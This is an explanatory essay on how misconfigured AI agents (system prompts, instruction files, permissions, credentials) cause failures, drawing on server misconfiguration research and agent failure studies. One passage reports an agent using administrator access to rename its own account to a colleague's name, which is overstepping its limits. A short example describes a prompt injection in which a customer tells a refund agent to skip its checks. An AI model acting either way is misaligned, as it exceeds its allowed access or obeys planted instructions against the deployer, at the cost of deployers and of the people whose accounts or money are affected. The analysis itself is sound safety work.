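# Misconfiguration as a Cause of AI Agent Safety Failures

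## What an agent's configuration contains and what counts as an error in it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and act. The software, called the harness, sends the model text, and the model answers with a request such as "look up order 1182". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and repeats these steps until the task ends. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) divides coding agents into the same two parts, model and harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. Other companies build agents that answer customers or handle payments.

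The same model in the same harness can do very different things depending on how the deployer (the person or company that puts the agent to work) configures it. An agent's configuration is everything the deployer sets, outside the model and the harness code, that determines what the agent does. A misconfiguration, or configuration error, is a configuration under which working software does something its deployer did not intend. Systems researchers have studied such errors in servers and cloud services for more than twenty years and distinguish several kinds, from mistyped values to settings that conflict.

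Misconfiguration is an old problem that agents share and add to, because much of an agent's configuration is ordinary prose. The thesis is that configuration errors cause a substantial share of AI agents' safety failures, and that safety work gives these errors too little attention. A safety failure here is an action by an agent that causes or risks harm that its deployer had not accepted.

### The parts of a configuration

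| Part | What it settles | Who writes it | What interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and parameters | Which model runs, with how much effort and for how many steps | Deployer | A program |
| System prompt | The agent's role and standing rules | Deployer | The model |
| Instruction files | Working rules and facts about the project or business | Organization, team, individual users, sometimes a model | The model |
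| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, purpose and inputs | The tool's developer, often an outside company | Mostly the model |
| Permissions | Which tool calls run, wait for a person or fail | Deployer, organization, users who answer approval prompts | Usually a program |
| Credentials | Which accounts and services the agent can use | Deployer | A program |
| Network and sandbox | Which hosts and files the agent can reach | Deployer | A program |

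The last column matters most. A structured setting, such as a list of permitted hosts, has a name and a value that a program reads. A natural-language setting, such as "Ask a colleague before you delete anything", is an instruction or description in ordinary language that only the model interprets. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness enforces structured settings whatever the model decides, while instruction files shape the model's behavior but enforce nothing. Anthropic states this more bluntly, as "Model behavior is not a security control", in *Cloud environment setup*, a guide to the sandboxes (closed-off computers) in which its hosted agents run.

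An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness adds to the model's context, the text the model receives as input. Dos Santos and colleagues cite earlier work that found the most common sections cover software architecture, development rules, project overviews and testing. People sometimes have the model draft the file, for example with Claude Code's `/init` command, which has the model inspect the project first.

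Tool definitions fall between the two kinds of setting. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists three parts of a definition: a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which specifies the tool's parameters in machine-readable form. The model reads all three, and Anthropic calls a detailed description by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs. Yet the deployer may not have written any of that description, because many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard (the Model Context Protocol). Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes what these servers supply as third-party capabilities.

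Even a structured permission setting can leave a decision to a model. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three options for the company's hosted agents: `always_allow` runs a tool without confirmation, `always_ask` pauses for a person, and `auto` has the server evaluate each call in context, including what the user has asked for. OpenAI's *Config sample* explains that setting Codex's approval policy to `on-request` lets the model decide when to ask. Users also create permissions without opening a settings file. When a developer answers a Claude Code prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness saves a rule that allows the command in future.

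Vendors have tried to let the model use credentials without ever reading them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a vault that stores keys, so that the agent's sandbox holds only a placeholder. In OpenAI's equivalent, a network proxy swaps the placeholder for the real secret, but only for approved hosts. Network settings apply literally. In Anthropic's hosted sandboxes, an entry for `example.com` allows that exact host but not `www.example.com`.

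### From files on disk to the text the model reads

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in the directory `shop/payments/` and starts Claude Code. The harness works out the structured settings from several places, which Anthropic ranks in five levels. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. settings that the organization manages centrally
2. settings the developer passes on the command line
3. the developer's private file for this project
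4. the file the team shares through version control
5. the developer's own file for all projects

When a setting takes a single value, the harness uses the one from the level with the highest precedence. If the team's file names one model and a developer's private file names another, the harness uses the model in the private file, for that developer only. With a few exceptions, the harness combines lists, so a list of allowed commands in one file can add to the list in another but cannot remove anything from it. Codex has its own order of precedence, in which a user's file overrides the machine's system file and both override the built-in defaults. An organization can also prohibit particular values, such as a policy of never asking for approval, as OpenAI's *Config basics* describes.

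Instruction files follow different rules. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md in the working directory and every directory above it, then joins the files it finds, starting with the outermost, so the text from `shop/` comes before the text from `shop/payments/`. The organization's instructions and the developer's personal instructions come before both. Files can import other files, up to four steps deep. No file overrides another, and Anthropic warns that if a personal rule conflicts with a project rule, the model may follow either one.

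OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex loads AGENTS.md files. In each directory from the project root down, Codex takes at most one file, choosing AGENTS.override.md over AGENTS.md if both exist. It joins the files in that order and stops adding them once the total reaches 32 KiB, a limit the deployer can raise. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above, and it never reads AGENTS.override.md. If `shop/payments/` holds both an AGENTS.md and an AGENTS.override.md, and no CLAUDE.md is in the way, Codex loads the override file from that directory while Claude Code loads AGENTS.md, so two developers with the same files have agents working under different rules.

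The harness now assembles the text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes for a session, in tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Claude Code's own system prompt comes first, at 4,200 tokens. Anthropic does not publish it and the deployer does not write it, so it belongs to the harness and not to the configuration. After it come:

- notes the model saved in earlier sessions (680 tokens)
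- facts about the machine, such as the operating system and working directory (280)
- the names of tools from MCP servers (120)
- one-line descriptions of skills, which are packaged instructions the model can load when a task needs them (450)
- the developer's personal CLAUDE.md (320)
- the project's CLAUDE.md (1,800)

The developer's actual request, to fix a login bug, adds 45 tokens to the 7,850 already there.

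Claude Code delivers the CLAUDE.md text as a user message after the system prompt. When a deployer builds directly on Anthropic's API, the API composes a system prompt from the tool definitions, the deployer's own prompt and the tool configuration. In both cases the model receives one sequence of text, and any ranking among the instruction files is conveyed only by their position in it. OpenAI states that files closer to the working directory override earlier guidance because they appear later. Anthropic, by contrast, says that the model may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions.

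The text also changes during a session. Claude Code loads some rules only when the model opens a file that matches them. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The harness then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but Anthropic's *Context window* warns that rules tied to particular files are summarized with the rest of the conversation. Those rules return in full only when the model next opens a matching file.

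The harness applies structured settings again when the model requests a tool call. It first runs any hooks, which are commands the deployer has attached to fixed points in the loop, then checks the rules that deny a call, then the rules that require a person's consent. Anthropic specifies that a deny rule still blocks a call that a hook has approved. Permissions thus apply to an action the model has already chosen, after prose instructions have influenced that choice.

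### A refund agent

The following invented configuration is for an agent that handles refund requests at a small online shop. It contains no errors.

```yaml
# refund-agent.yaml (invented example)
model: example-model-1
system_prompt: "You handle refund requests for a small online shop."
environment: "This is the live shop. Refunds move real money."
tools:
  lookup_order: "Returns the items, prices and delivery status of one order."
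  issue_refund: "Pays an amount in US dollars back to the customer's card."
refund_limit_usd: 50
above_limit: wait_for_staff_approval
payment_credential: vault/payments-live
instruction_file: AGENTS.md
```

```
AGENTS.md (invented example)
Look up the order first. Refund only items that arrived damaged or never arrived.
For a refund over $50, ask a member of staff and wait for approval.
```

The model reads the system prompt, the sentence about the environment, the two tool descriptions and AGENTS.md, while programs read the rest. The shop needs its own program to enforce the limit and the approval rule. On Anthropic's hosted service, for instance, permission policies do not apply to custom tools, which run in the deployer's application, so the application has to decide whether each call goes ahead. The shop's payment program therefore pays refunds of up to $50 at once and holds larger ones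 until a staff member approves them. The credential opens the live payment account, which matches the statement that the shop is live, and the $50 limit in AGENTS.md matches the one in the structured setting.

When a customer's $30 mug arrives broken, the agent looks up the order and issues a refund, since the amount is within the limit. For a $120 coat that never arrived, the agent asks staff. If the model called `issue_refund` without asking, the payment program would still hold the money.

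### Misconfiguration, bugs, model faults and attacks

This agent can pay out money wrongly even when every line of its configuration is as the shop wants it. Suppose the payment program checks a refund against the limit before adding the shipping fee, so that a $48 refund leaves the account as $56 without approval. That is a software bug, because the setting is right but the code mishandles it, and a programmer has to fix the code.

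The distinction is harder to apply when one team writes both. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) evaluated 835 agent configurations from GitHub and found that 46% of production configurations define the agent's behavior partly in YAML, the settings format in the example above, and partly in Python code. Someone who reads only the settings file cannot tell what such an agent will do, and a wrong refund limit might be in either place.

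A model fault is an error the model makes even though the configuration and the code are sound. For example, the order record shows that a parcel arrived intact and the instructions are clear, but the model misreads the record and refunds $30. Natural-language settings blur this boundary as well, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the model will strictly follow an instruction file, "especially for vague or conflicting instructions". One workable test is whether a careful new employee, given only the same text, would have done what the deployer wanted. If so, the model is at fault, but if the employee would have been just as likely to go wrong, the text is at fault.

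An attack requires someone who intends the failure. For example, a customer writes in a complaint that staff have already confirmed the damage and that the agent should skip its checks, and the model pays $45 for an undamaged item. This is prompt injection, in which instructions in the content an agent reads change what it does next. The configuration did not cause the attack, though the $50 limit capped each payment. In other incidents, an attacker succeeds because a permission was looser than the deployer intended, and then both the attack and the misconfiguration are causes.

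A developer using Claude Code in the VS Code editor might grow tired of approving the same command. The approval prompt offers a choice of files in which to save the answer, and the developer picks the project's shared file, intending only to stop the prompts for themselves. Once colleagues receive the file and mark the folder as trusted, the agent runs that command without asking them. This is a misconfiguration in the strict sense because the team never meant to give that permission, even though every program worked as designed and every value is valid.

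This definition depends on the deployer's intent, so the same file can be correct for one deployer and an error for another. A $500 refund limit, for example, would suit a furniture store. For the same reason, a misconfiguration doesn't require anyone to be at fault. In a borderline case from Claude Code, a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md, and one developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md, a file for private notes that stays out of version control. The harness counts that file as a CLAUDE.md, so it stops reading AGENTS.md for that developer, whose sessions then run without the team's rules. One could fairly call this a design flaw in the harness, but the harness behaves as Anthropic documents, and a setting that loads both files fixes the problem. It counts as a misconfiguration because neither the team nor the developer intended the result, even though each file is harmless alone and nobody typed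 anything wrong.

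## What systems research found about configuration errors

Server administrators have long made configuration errors, both simple ones such as a mistyped setting and ones in which every value is valid. In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) made one of the first systematic counts of real cases. There were few earlier counts because hardly anyone had kept rigorous records of misconfigurations. Of the 546 cases, 309 came from a commercial storage system that thousands of customers use. The other 237 came from four open-source systems: the CentOS operating system, the MySQL database, the Apache web server and OpenLDAP, which stores directories of users.

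Xu, Pandey and Klemmer (2016) explain in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* that the storage cases came from a random sample of 1,000 customer cases. More than half of the sample were questions about how to configure the system, and the researchers excluded these because nothing had gone wrong yet.

Depending on the system, between 70.0% and 85.5% of the misconfigurations were mistakes in parameters, which are structured settings such as a port number or a memory limit. The rest involved software components that were incompatible or wrongly set up. Of the parameter mistakes, 38.1% to 53.7% were illegal values, which clearly break a rule of format or content. Yin and colleagues see this as a reason to build automatic checkers. The other 46.3% to 61.9% broke no such rule. Inconsistencies between parameters accounted for 12.2% to 29.7% of the parameter mistakes. Of all the misconfigurations,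 21.7% to 57.3% involved settings outside the system under study, some of them on a different machine.

One case can count toward several of these figures, so they do not add up to 100%. Multiplying the extremes puts illegal parameters at roughly 27% to 46% of all cases. The percentages vary widely between systems, especially for outside settings, so a percentage from a database or storage system is a poor guide to the exact percentage for agents, though the kinds of error carry over better.

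### Six kinds of error

The server examples below come from *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which collected cases that users posted online.

- An illegal value breaks a stated rule of format, type or range. One MySQL user typed `query_cache_size-128M`, with a hyphen where the equals sign belonged.
- A legal but wrong value breaks no stated rule and still does not do what the deployer wants. MySQL's default memory buffer of 128 MB is a valid size, but it was too small for one user's workload, and the database kept shutting itself down.
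- An inconsistency is a pair of settings, or a setting and its environment, that are each acceptable alone and wrong together. Another MySQL user set `read_buffer_size` higher than `max_allowed_packet`, and the database broke down while importing data.
- An external setting causes trouble from outside the system that the administrator is working on. Connections to one server timed out because a firewall blocked port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, and the administrator did not know about the firewall's rule.
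- An incompatible version is a component that works, but not with the other components present. Apache 2.4 failed to run for a user whose PHP module did not match it.
- A missing component is one that the software needs and cannot find. A user of the web server Nginx put a Node.js component in the wrong folder, and the system failed.

These kinds overlap. The firewall case is also an inconsistency, between a server that is set to receive traffic on a port and a network that does not deliver it. The distinctions are still useful because each kind requires different knowledge to detect. To find an illegal value, a checker needs only the rule and the line that breaks it. To find an inconsistency, it needs both settings and the relation between them, which Liu and colleagues note is often missing from user manuals. Finding problems with external settings, versions or missing components requires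 examining the machine and the network as well as the file. To recognize a legal but wrong value, someone has to know what the deployer wants.

Suppose an employee of the refund shop means to type `refund_limit_usd: 50` but types 500. A program that reads only this line could not detect the error, because the new value is a positive number in the right place. But under AGENTS.md, the agent must still ask staff about any refund over $50, so anyone who compares the two files can find the inconsistency. If the employee had copied the 500 into both files, only a person who knew the shop's policy would see the mistake.

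Illegal values made up about 40% to 50% of parameter mistakes in servers, and they are the easiest kind to detect automatically. They almost never occur in the natural-language part of an agent's configuration, because a sentence in AGENTS.md has no required format or permitted range. The sentence can still be false, vague or out of date, but whether it is an error depends on what the deployer meant or what is true of the environment.

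### A classification by root cause

Liu and colleagues started with 168,054 questions about MySQL, PHP, Apache, Nginx, the database PostgreSQL, the data-processing system Hadoop and other software. The questions came from two help sites, Stack Overflow and ServerFault, and from GitHub, mailing lists and official forums. A search for terms such as "configuration error" narrowed these to 2,313. The researchers read them and kept 823, each with an accepted answer and a fix that changed the configuration. Five computer science graduates sorted the cases by root cause, spending at least 20 minutes on each and bringing in a third person when two disagreed.

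They object that the older classification sorts errors by where they occur in the system (a parameter, the compatibility of two modules, some other component) and so reveals little about why they happened. In their example, a program loaded a large dataset and ran out of memory because someone had set `memory_limit` very low. They argue that this would be an ambiguous "component" case under the 2011 scheme. The example isn't their best, since `memory_limit` is plainly a parameter, but the general objection is fair. "Parameter mistake" covers a typing slip, a wrong belief about what a setting does and a wrong belief about the machine, and those need different remedies. Their own scheme has four root causes.

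| Root cause | Cases | Including | Closest kinds in the list above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 111 (13%) | 52 syntax errors | Illegal value, inconsistency |
| Resource unavailability | 240 (29%) | 165 paths, addresses or other identifiers that pointed to nothing | External setting |
| Component-dependency error | 119 (14%) | 56 mismatched versions | Incompatible version, missing component |
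| Misunderstanding of configuration effects | 353 (43%) | 317 cases where the software ran but did not do what the user expected | Legal but wrong value |

Constraint violations include most of the careless mistakes. Of the 52 syntax errors, 36 came from slips such as misspellings and stray punctuation. Constraint violations also include 26 cases in which the user put a setting in the wrong place. In 11 of these, the user was confused by how the software spreads its configuration over several files. One Apache user repeatedly edited `httpd.conf` to no effect because a second file overrode it. Coding agents also combine several files, so their users can likewise edit the wrong one.

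The same mistake can have different effects in different software. If a user specifies Nginx's `try_files` option twice, Nginx loses one of the two values and gives no warning. When a Hadoop user pasted the same configuration block twice, Hadoop stopped with a fatal error.

The 13% for constraint violations is much lower than the 27% to 46% that the 2011 figures imply for illegal parameters, even though the category also includes some inconsistencies. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, because a file path that doesn't exist counts here as an unavailable resource but could reasonably be called an illegal value. People also have little reason to post a question about a missing bracket if the error message gives the line number. The other shares are closer to the 2011 figures. The 29% for unavailable resources falls within the earlier range for external settings, and the 14% for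 component dependencies is just below the 14.5% to 30.0% of misconfigurations that were not parameter mistakes in 2011.

The largest group, at 43%, consists of settings that the software accepted, mostly without an error message, but that the user had misunderstood. In one case, a developer using the web framework Django wanted to block unauthorized visitors from media files, but an option called `autoindex` was on, and anyone with the address could open the files.

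Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for such misunderstandings. Cheap cloud computing and free software have brought in many administrators with little training, but the usual way to configure a server is still to edit a text file, which takes expertise. The documentation is in a separate manual, which for MySQL 5.5 is 4,502 pages long. Only about a third of the ServerFault questions they sampled concerned errors. The largest group, 39%, came from people who did not yet know how to do what they wanted. Someone writing an instruction file for an agent doesn't have to learn a syntax, but they still have to know what effect each line will have, and they can't look up in a manual how a model will interpret a particular sentence.

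### Outages at three internet services

Forum posts show which settings confuse people, but outage records are better for showing how much damage followed. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examines problem reports and post-mortems from three large services, called Online (a portal), Content (a hosting service) and ReadMostly because their real names were confidential. The researchers found 61 failures at Online, 56 at Content and 21 at ReadMostly that kept users out or noticeably degraded the service. Operators had often entered the wrong root cause in the problem-tracking databases, so the researchers read the written account of each problem. They attributed each failure to the first component that failed in the chain of events, and counted the human operator as a component.

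Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of the three services, Online and Content. At all three, more than half of the operator errors that led to a service failure were configuration errors, and at one nearly all were. Most happened during routine work such as upgrading software or replacing hardware. Operator errors also often took much longer to repair than other faults.

At ReadMostly, by contrast, network problems caused 76% of failures. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute this to simpler and better-tested software, more spare machines and fewer day-to-day changes. If they are right, the number of configuration errors at a service depends partly on how often people change the configuration. That is a reason to expect many such errors in agents, whose instructions users can edit at any time.

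Hardware and software faults outnumbered operator errors in the 501 component failures recorded at Online and Content. Most of these faults never reached users, because another machine took over. A wrong configuration file usually applies to all or much of the service, including the spare machines, so redundancy gives little protection. It would give the refund shop just as little if the shop ran a hundred copies of its agent from one file with a wrong limit.

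Two of the outages show kinds of error from the list above. At Online, a mail server delivered users' posts to moderated newsgroups after a script had verified the sender. The script needed a small background program to look up usernames. An operator who did not know this configured the server not to run that program, and the server then discarded every post it received. The error was a missing component, and the programs still running all worked as designed. In the second case, an outside company that provided one of Online's services restricted the internet addresses from which users could connect, and accidentally shut out Online's customers. Online's staff had changed nothing, and they had trouble diagnosing the problem because their software reported errors poorly and the two companies communicated badly.

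A third incident, not included in the count, destroyed one company's problem-tracking database during the study. A configuration problem between the database machine and the machine with the tape drive had stopped tape backups for a year and a half. The staff considered fixing it a low priority because the company also copied the data to a second machine every night. Then the disk holding the original failed, and that evening an operator who did not know about the failure erased the second machine. Oppenheimer and colleagues ask whether leaving the tape backup broken was an operator error and decide that it was, though an understandable one. Someone else could have classified the incident as a disk failure. When failures have several causes, the share attributed to configuration depends on such decisions.

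### How much the frequency figures can support

The sets of 546 and 823 misconfigurations do not show how often configuration causes failures, because the researchers selected only misconfigurations. The percentages describe the mix of errors within each set. Estimating frequency requires records that also include failures with other causes.

Xu and colleagues report that configuration problems accounted for 27% of technical support cases at a major US storage company. Zhou reports a similar share among several thousand cases at an enterprise systems provider, where misconfiguration directly caused 25% and software bugs caused 5% (*Yuanyuan Zhou, University of California, San Diego*, a 2011 research summary on the website of the storage company NetApp).

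The 27% of support cases attributed to configuration probably includes many in which the customer only had a question. More than half of the 1,000 sampled storage cases were questions about configuration. If configuration accounted for only 27% of all support cases, the sample must have come from cases the company had already labeled as configuration problems. If the 309 misconfigurations are what remained of that sample, actual errors made up roughly 8% of all support cases (0.309 × 27%). This is hard to reconcile with the 25% that Zhou attributes directly to misconfiguration. If both figures describe the same company, misconfigurations still outnumber software bugs, but by less than two to one instead of five to one.

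In *How Hadoop Clusters Break*, Rabkin and Katz (2013) examined several hundred support tickets for Hadoop, which runs across clusters of many machines. They also found that misconfigurations were the dominant cause of failures. Xu and colleagues reported that this was true by both number of cases and support time. Rabkin and Katz partly blamed the software, which had recurring design mistakes and lacked features that would have helped its users.

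Tickets and forum posts over-represent errors that users notice and cannot fix alone. A person who sees a clear message about a mistyped port corrects it without asking for help, and an error with no visible symptom goes unreported. Ticket counts can also overstate configuration errors relative to software bugs, because tickets about a bug stop once the vendor fixes it for everyone, while each new customer can make the same configuration error again. A high share of tickets shows that misconfiguration takes up a lot of users' and support staff's time, but it does not measure the share of serious failures that misconfiguration causes.

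Outage reports come closer to measuring harm, but the 138 service failures that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied come from three large companies with operators on duty around the clock. They consider their data representative of large services that write their own software. Configuration's share of failures could be lower or higher at smaller firms. If a firm has only one server, a dead disk takes the site down just as a bad setting does, which would lower the share. But the person who configures that server may have no training, which would raise it.

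The share also changes over time. The computer scientist Jim Gray, whose work Oppenheimer and colleagues review, found in 1986 that operator error caused 42% of failures in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers and software caused 25%. Three years later, he put system operations at 15% and software at 55%. Operator error also includes mistakes unrelated to configuration, such as shutting down the wrong machine. The evidence supports the claim that misconfiguration is among the leading causes of failure in the server systems researchers have examined, but it does not support a single percentage for those systems, let alone one for agents.

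For safety, the biggest gap in these records is in cases where settings were too permissive. Oppenheimer and colleagues left out security incidents because the three companies did not record them consistently. Only 36 of the 823 forum cases involved security risks or slow performance. A low count is to be expected on a help forum, since administrators rarely ask for help because their server grants too much access.

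Finding such errors requires a deliberate search. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used red and blue teams, which test networks by attacking and defending them. From the teams' work, NSA and CISA (2023) compiled a list of ten common misconfigurations, and they advise software makers to eliminate default passwords, among other measures. A default password works for the system's owner, who has no reason to open a support ticket about it and will see no outage until an attacker tries it.

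## How often configuration is at fault when agents fail

Four studies of AI agent failures give figures for configuration's share that range from 3.5% to 41.8%, mainly because they count different things under similar names. None measures configuration's share of safety failures.

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs that developers reported or fixed while building agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined closed GitHub issues from projects in which several agents work together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used records of failed runs instead.

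| Study | Sample | Who labeled it | Share closest to misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agents | Mostly two PhD students working independently | 18.1% of bugs on Stack Overflow, 16.7% on GitHub |
| Rehman and colleagues | 944 issues from 21 multi-agent projects | One author, with others reviewing | 3.5% of problems, 6.3% of known causes, 15.0% of known fixes |
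| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems | A language model (Claude) | 4% of runs, which began with a defective brief |
| Cemri and colleagues | Over 200 runs of seven multi-agent systems | Human experts and a language model | 41.8% of failures, under "specification issues" |

The labels are not equally reliable. The two PhD students, who settled disagreements at regular checkpoints, reached 0.93 for type of bug on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three of the experts working with Cemri and colleagues started at 0.24 and reached 0.88 only after rewriting the definitions, so the categories are evidently hard to apply. Wang and colleagues report no agreement score between human labelers. As an outside check, they compared Claude's labels with earlier human labels for 88 of the runs. In 59% of these, Claude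 placed the original error within one step of the one people had marked as decisive.

### What each study counts as configuration

Islam and colleagues define a configuration bug as a wrong parameter or an incorrectly set up environment. They put prompts with missing parts or incorrect instructions in a separate category, which accounts for 6.3% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 5.6% of the GitHub bugs. Counting these prompt bugs as configuration bugs raises the configuration share from 18.1% to 24.4% on Stack Overflow and from 16.7% to 22.3% on GitHub.

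The share rises further under the definition that server researchers used, which also covered incompatible versions and missing components. Islam and colleagues file most of these problems under "API bugs", which make up 18.8% of the Stack Overflow bugs. They attribute 61.88% of API bugs to version conflicts or unmet requirements. Counting these adds about 11.6 percentage points and brings the total to 36%. The figure for the same posts can therefore be 18% or 36%, depending on the definition.

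The narrower definition leaves out errors in written instructions. Suppose an employee misunderstands the shop's policy and edits the refund agent's AGENTS.md to read "Refund items that arrived damaged, late or not at all". A customer's $30 mug then arrives intact but two days late, and the agent refunds the $30. Every structured setting is correct, and the model has followed its instructions. A researcher who counts only parameters and environments would find no configuration error, even though the only thing wrong is the instruction in AGENTS.md.

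Counting every prompting bug as misconfiguration can also overstate how often configuration is at fault, because the category includes software bugs, such as code that fails to insert a variable into a prompt. Badly specified prompts, such as those with ambiguous wording or missing context, were the root cause of only 3.5% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 4.7% of the GitHub bugs. These figures are probably underestimates for deployed agents, since a vague sentence rarely produces an error message.

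Rehman and colleagues recorded each issue's reported problem, cause and fix separately, and configuration's share differs across the three. They could identify a cause for only 57.2% of the issues and a fix for 45.2%. Configuration's share is highest among fixes, where "adjust configuration" includes refining prompts. But a configuration fix is weak evidence of a configuration cause, because people also change settings to get around a fault in the code.

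The 6.3% of causes is the most relevant of the three figures, but it includes some software bugs and leaves out some misconfiguration. In one of the examples behind it, a program used a fixed path and ignored the user's settings. In another, the software ignored the model configuration it had received and looked for an obsolete file. Both are software bugs under the definition used here, since the user had set the right values. Conversely, one developer found that an agent could use tools registered for a different agent. Rehman and colleagues classify this as a tool issue, although they say such errors typically arise when a group's configuration does not properly define which agent may use which tool.

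Their cross-tabulation also shows that symptoms predict causes poorly. Of the 34 configuration causes, twelve led to symptoms classed as "implementation issues" and only seven to symptoms classed as "environment and configuration issues".

The highest figure in the table is the least informative about configuration. Cemri and colleagues include five kinds of failure under specification issues:

- repeating steps already completed (17.1% of all failures)
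- disobeying the task specification (11.0%)
- not knowing when to stop (9.8%)
- losing the conversation history (3.3%)
- disobeying the role specification (0.5%)

If an agent disobeys a specification that was clear enough for a careful new employee to follow, the model is at fault. Losing the history is more likely to be a fault in the harness. Not knowing when to stop is the failure most likely to be a misconfiguration, because the deployer may have forgotten to say when the task is finished. An expanded version of the study, from October 2025, calls the category "system design issues" and puts it at 44.2%. The category still combines model faults, harness faults and possible configuration faults.

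Others have since read the label more literally. *ToMAS* (2026), which presents a benchmark for teams of agents, cites the study as showing that most failures come from "specification and coordination defects" rather than weaknesses in the base model. Cemri and colleagues partly encourage this reading by conjecturing that better models alone will not solve the problem. To test their view, they gave agents clearer roles and changed how the systems were organized. These changes raised the performance of ChatDev, a simulated software company, by 15.6%, but they concluded that simple fixes were not enough.

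Wang and colleagues applied the same failure labels to their own runs and then looked for where each error began. In 38 of the 49 runs in which an agent disobeyed the task specification, the error began with a wrong decision or a fabricated fact. In the whole sample, only four runs had errors that began with a specification whose defects the agent had no way to recognize. Even if all four were among the 49, the error in over 90% of those runs did not begin with a defective specification.

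Even the 4% is not all misconfiguration. In ten runs, including at least one of those four, an agent acting as manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. A model wrote those instructions during the run, so they were not part of any deployer's configuration. On the other hand, researchers prepare benchmark settings in advance. Nobody edits the instruction file halfway through or connects the agent to the wrong account, so misconfigurations are unlikely to appear in the sample.

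Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls could have caught each error. It judged that task contracts and scope rules, which fix the goal and the permitted actions before a run starts, could have caught the error in 67% of runs. Claude worked from the records, and nobody reran the agents with the rules in place. Configuration causes a small share of failures, but if this estimate is roughly right, better configuration could prevent many of the others.

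### Failures that do harm and failures that stop the program

Crashes account for 60.6% of the bugs that Islam and colleagues collected from Stack Overflow and 47.0% of those from GitHub. A refund agent that crashes on startup pays out nothing. Incorrect output is less common, at 16.6% and 14.9%, but more worrying for safety, because an agent with a wrong rule can still produce a complete and plausible result. These percentages cover bugs of all types, so they do not show how many of the configuration bugs were harmless crashes.

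Only three of the 944 issues in Rehman and colleagues' sample (0.3%) are security issues. In one of them, wrong user IDs led agents to return data belonging to other users. Issues in other categories could also have caused harm. Agents in a group chat built with AutoGen, a framework for building agents, were running code nobody intended them to run, so a user asked for a parameter to run only the code in the latest message.

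The studies of failed runs contain even less about safety. Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure if it does not achieve the task's objectives, which includes harmless failures such as wrong answers to benchmark questions. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system.

They also describe a more serious result from one released run that they did not include in their count. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

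Wang and colleagues reasonably trace this failure to the agent's decision to rename the account. But the agent didn't need administrator rights to ask a colleague a question, and an ordinary account would probably not have let it rename anyone. If the company never meant the agent to manage accounts, giving it an administrator login was a misconfiguration and a second cause. Investigators who look for the earliest mistake in a run will tend to miss permissions, because those were set before the run began.

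Configuration is a common reason why agents under development do not work, accounting for roughly one bug in six across these counts even with prompts excluded. The counts provide very little evidence for or against configuration being a common cause of safety failures, because they rarely include overly broad permissions. The server studies have the same gap.

### Whether safety work neglects configuration

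The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, gives misconfiguration its own entry in its list for web applications. "Security Misconfiguration" ranked fifth in the 2021 edition and second in the 2025 edition. OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications, published in December 2025, has no such entry. The closest entries are "Identity and Privilege Abuse" and "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". Both can begin with a bad setting, but they are named for what an attacker or an agent does with it.

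Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) has no general category for misconfiguration, but it lists incorrect permissions, insufficient isolation and excessive agency, all of which a deployer can cause through settings. Microsoft classifies these as failures that already occurred in other AI systems rather than as failures new to agents.

Security specialists clearly worry about permissions, so the claim of neglect is too strong if it means that nobody has noticed the problem. But these lists have no category that treats both an excessive permission and a false sentence in an instruction file as errors by the deployer. Sorting incidents by these lists therefore won't produce a figure for misconfiguration.

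Google DeepMind has given a reason for making such errors a lower priority. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's strategy for artificial general intelligence, divides risks into misuse, misalignment (in which the AI system itself acts against its developers' intentions), mistakes and broader structural risks. Harm from a misconfiguration would usually count as a mistake, because nobody is trying to cause it.

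DeepMind argues that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce risk when there is no adversary, and that it should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. DeepMind therefore expects severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and concentrates on those two.

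The argument is reasonable for severe harms, but it doesn't imply that smaller harms from misconfiguration are rare. DeepMind acknowledges that one reason human mistakes rarely cause severe harm is that "severe harm is a very high bar". A shop losing a few thousand dollars in refunds falls far below that bar.

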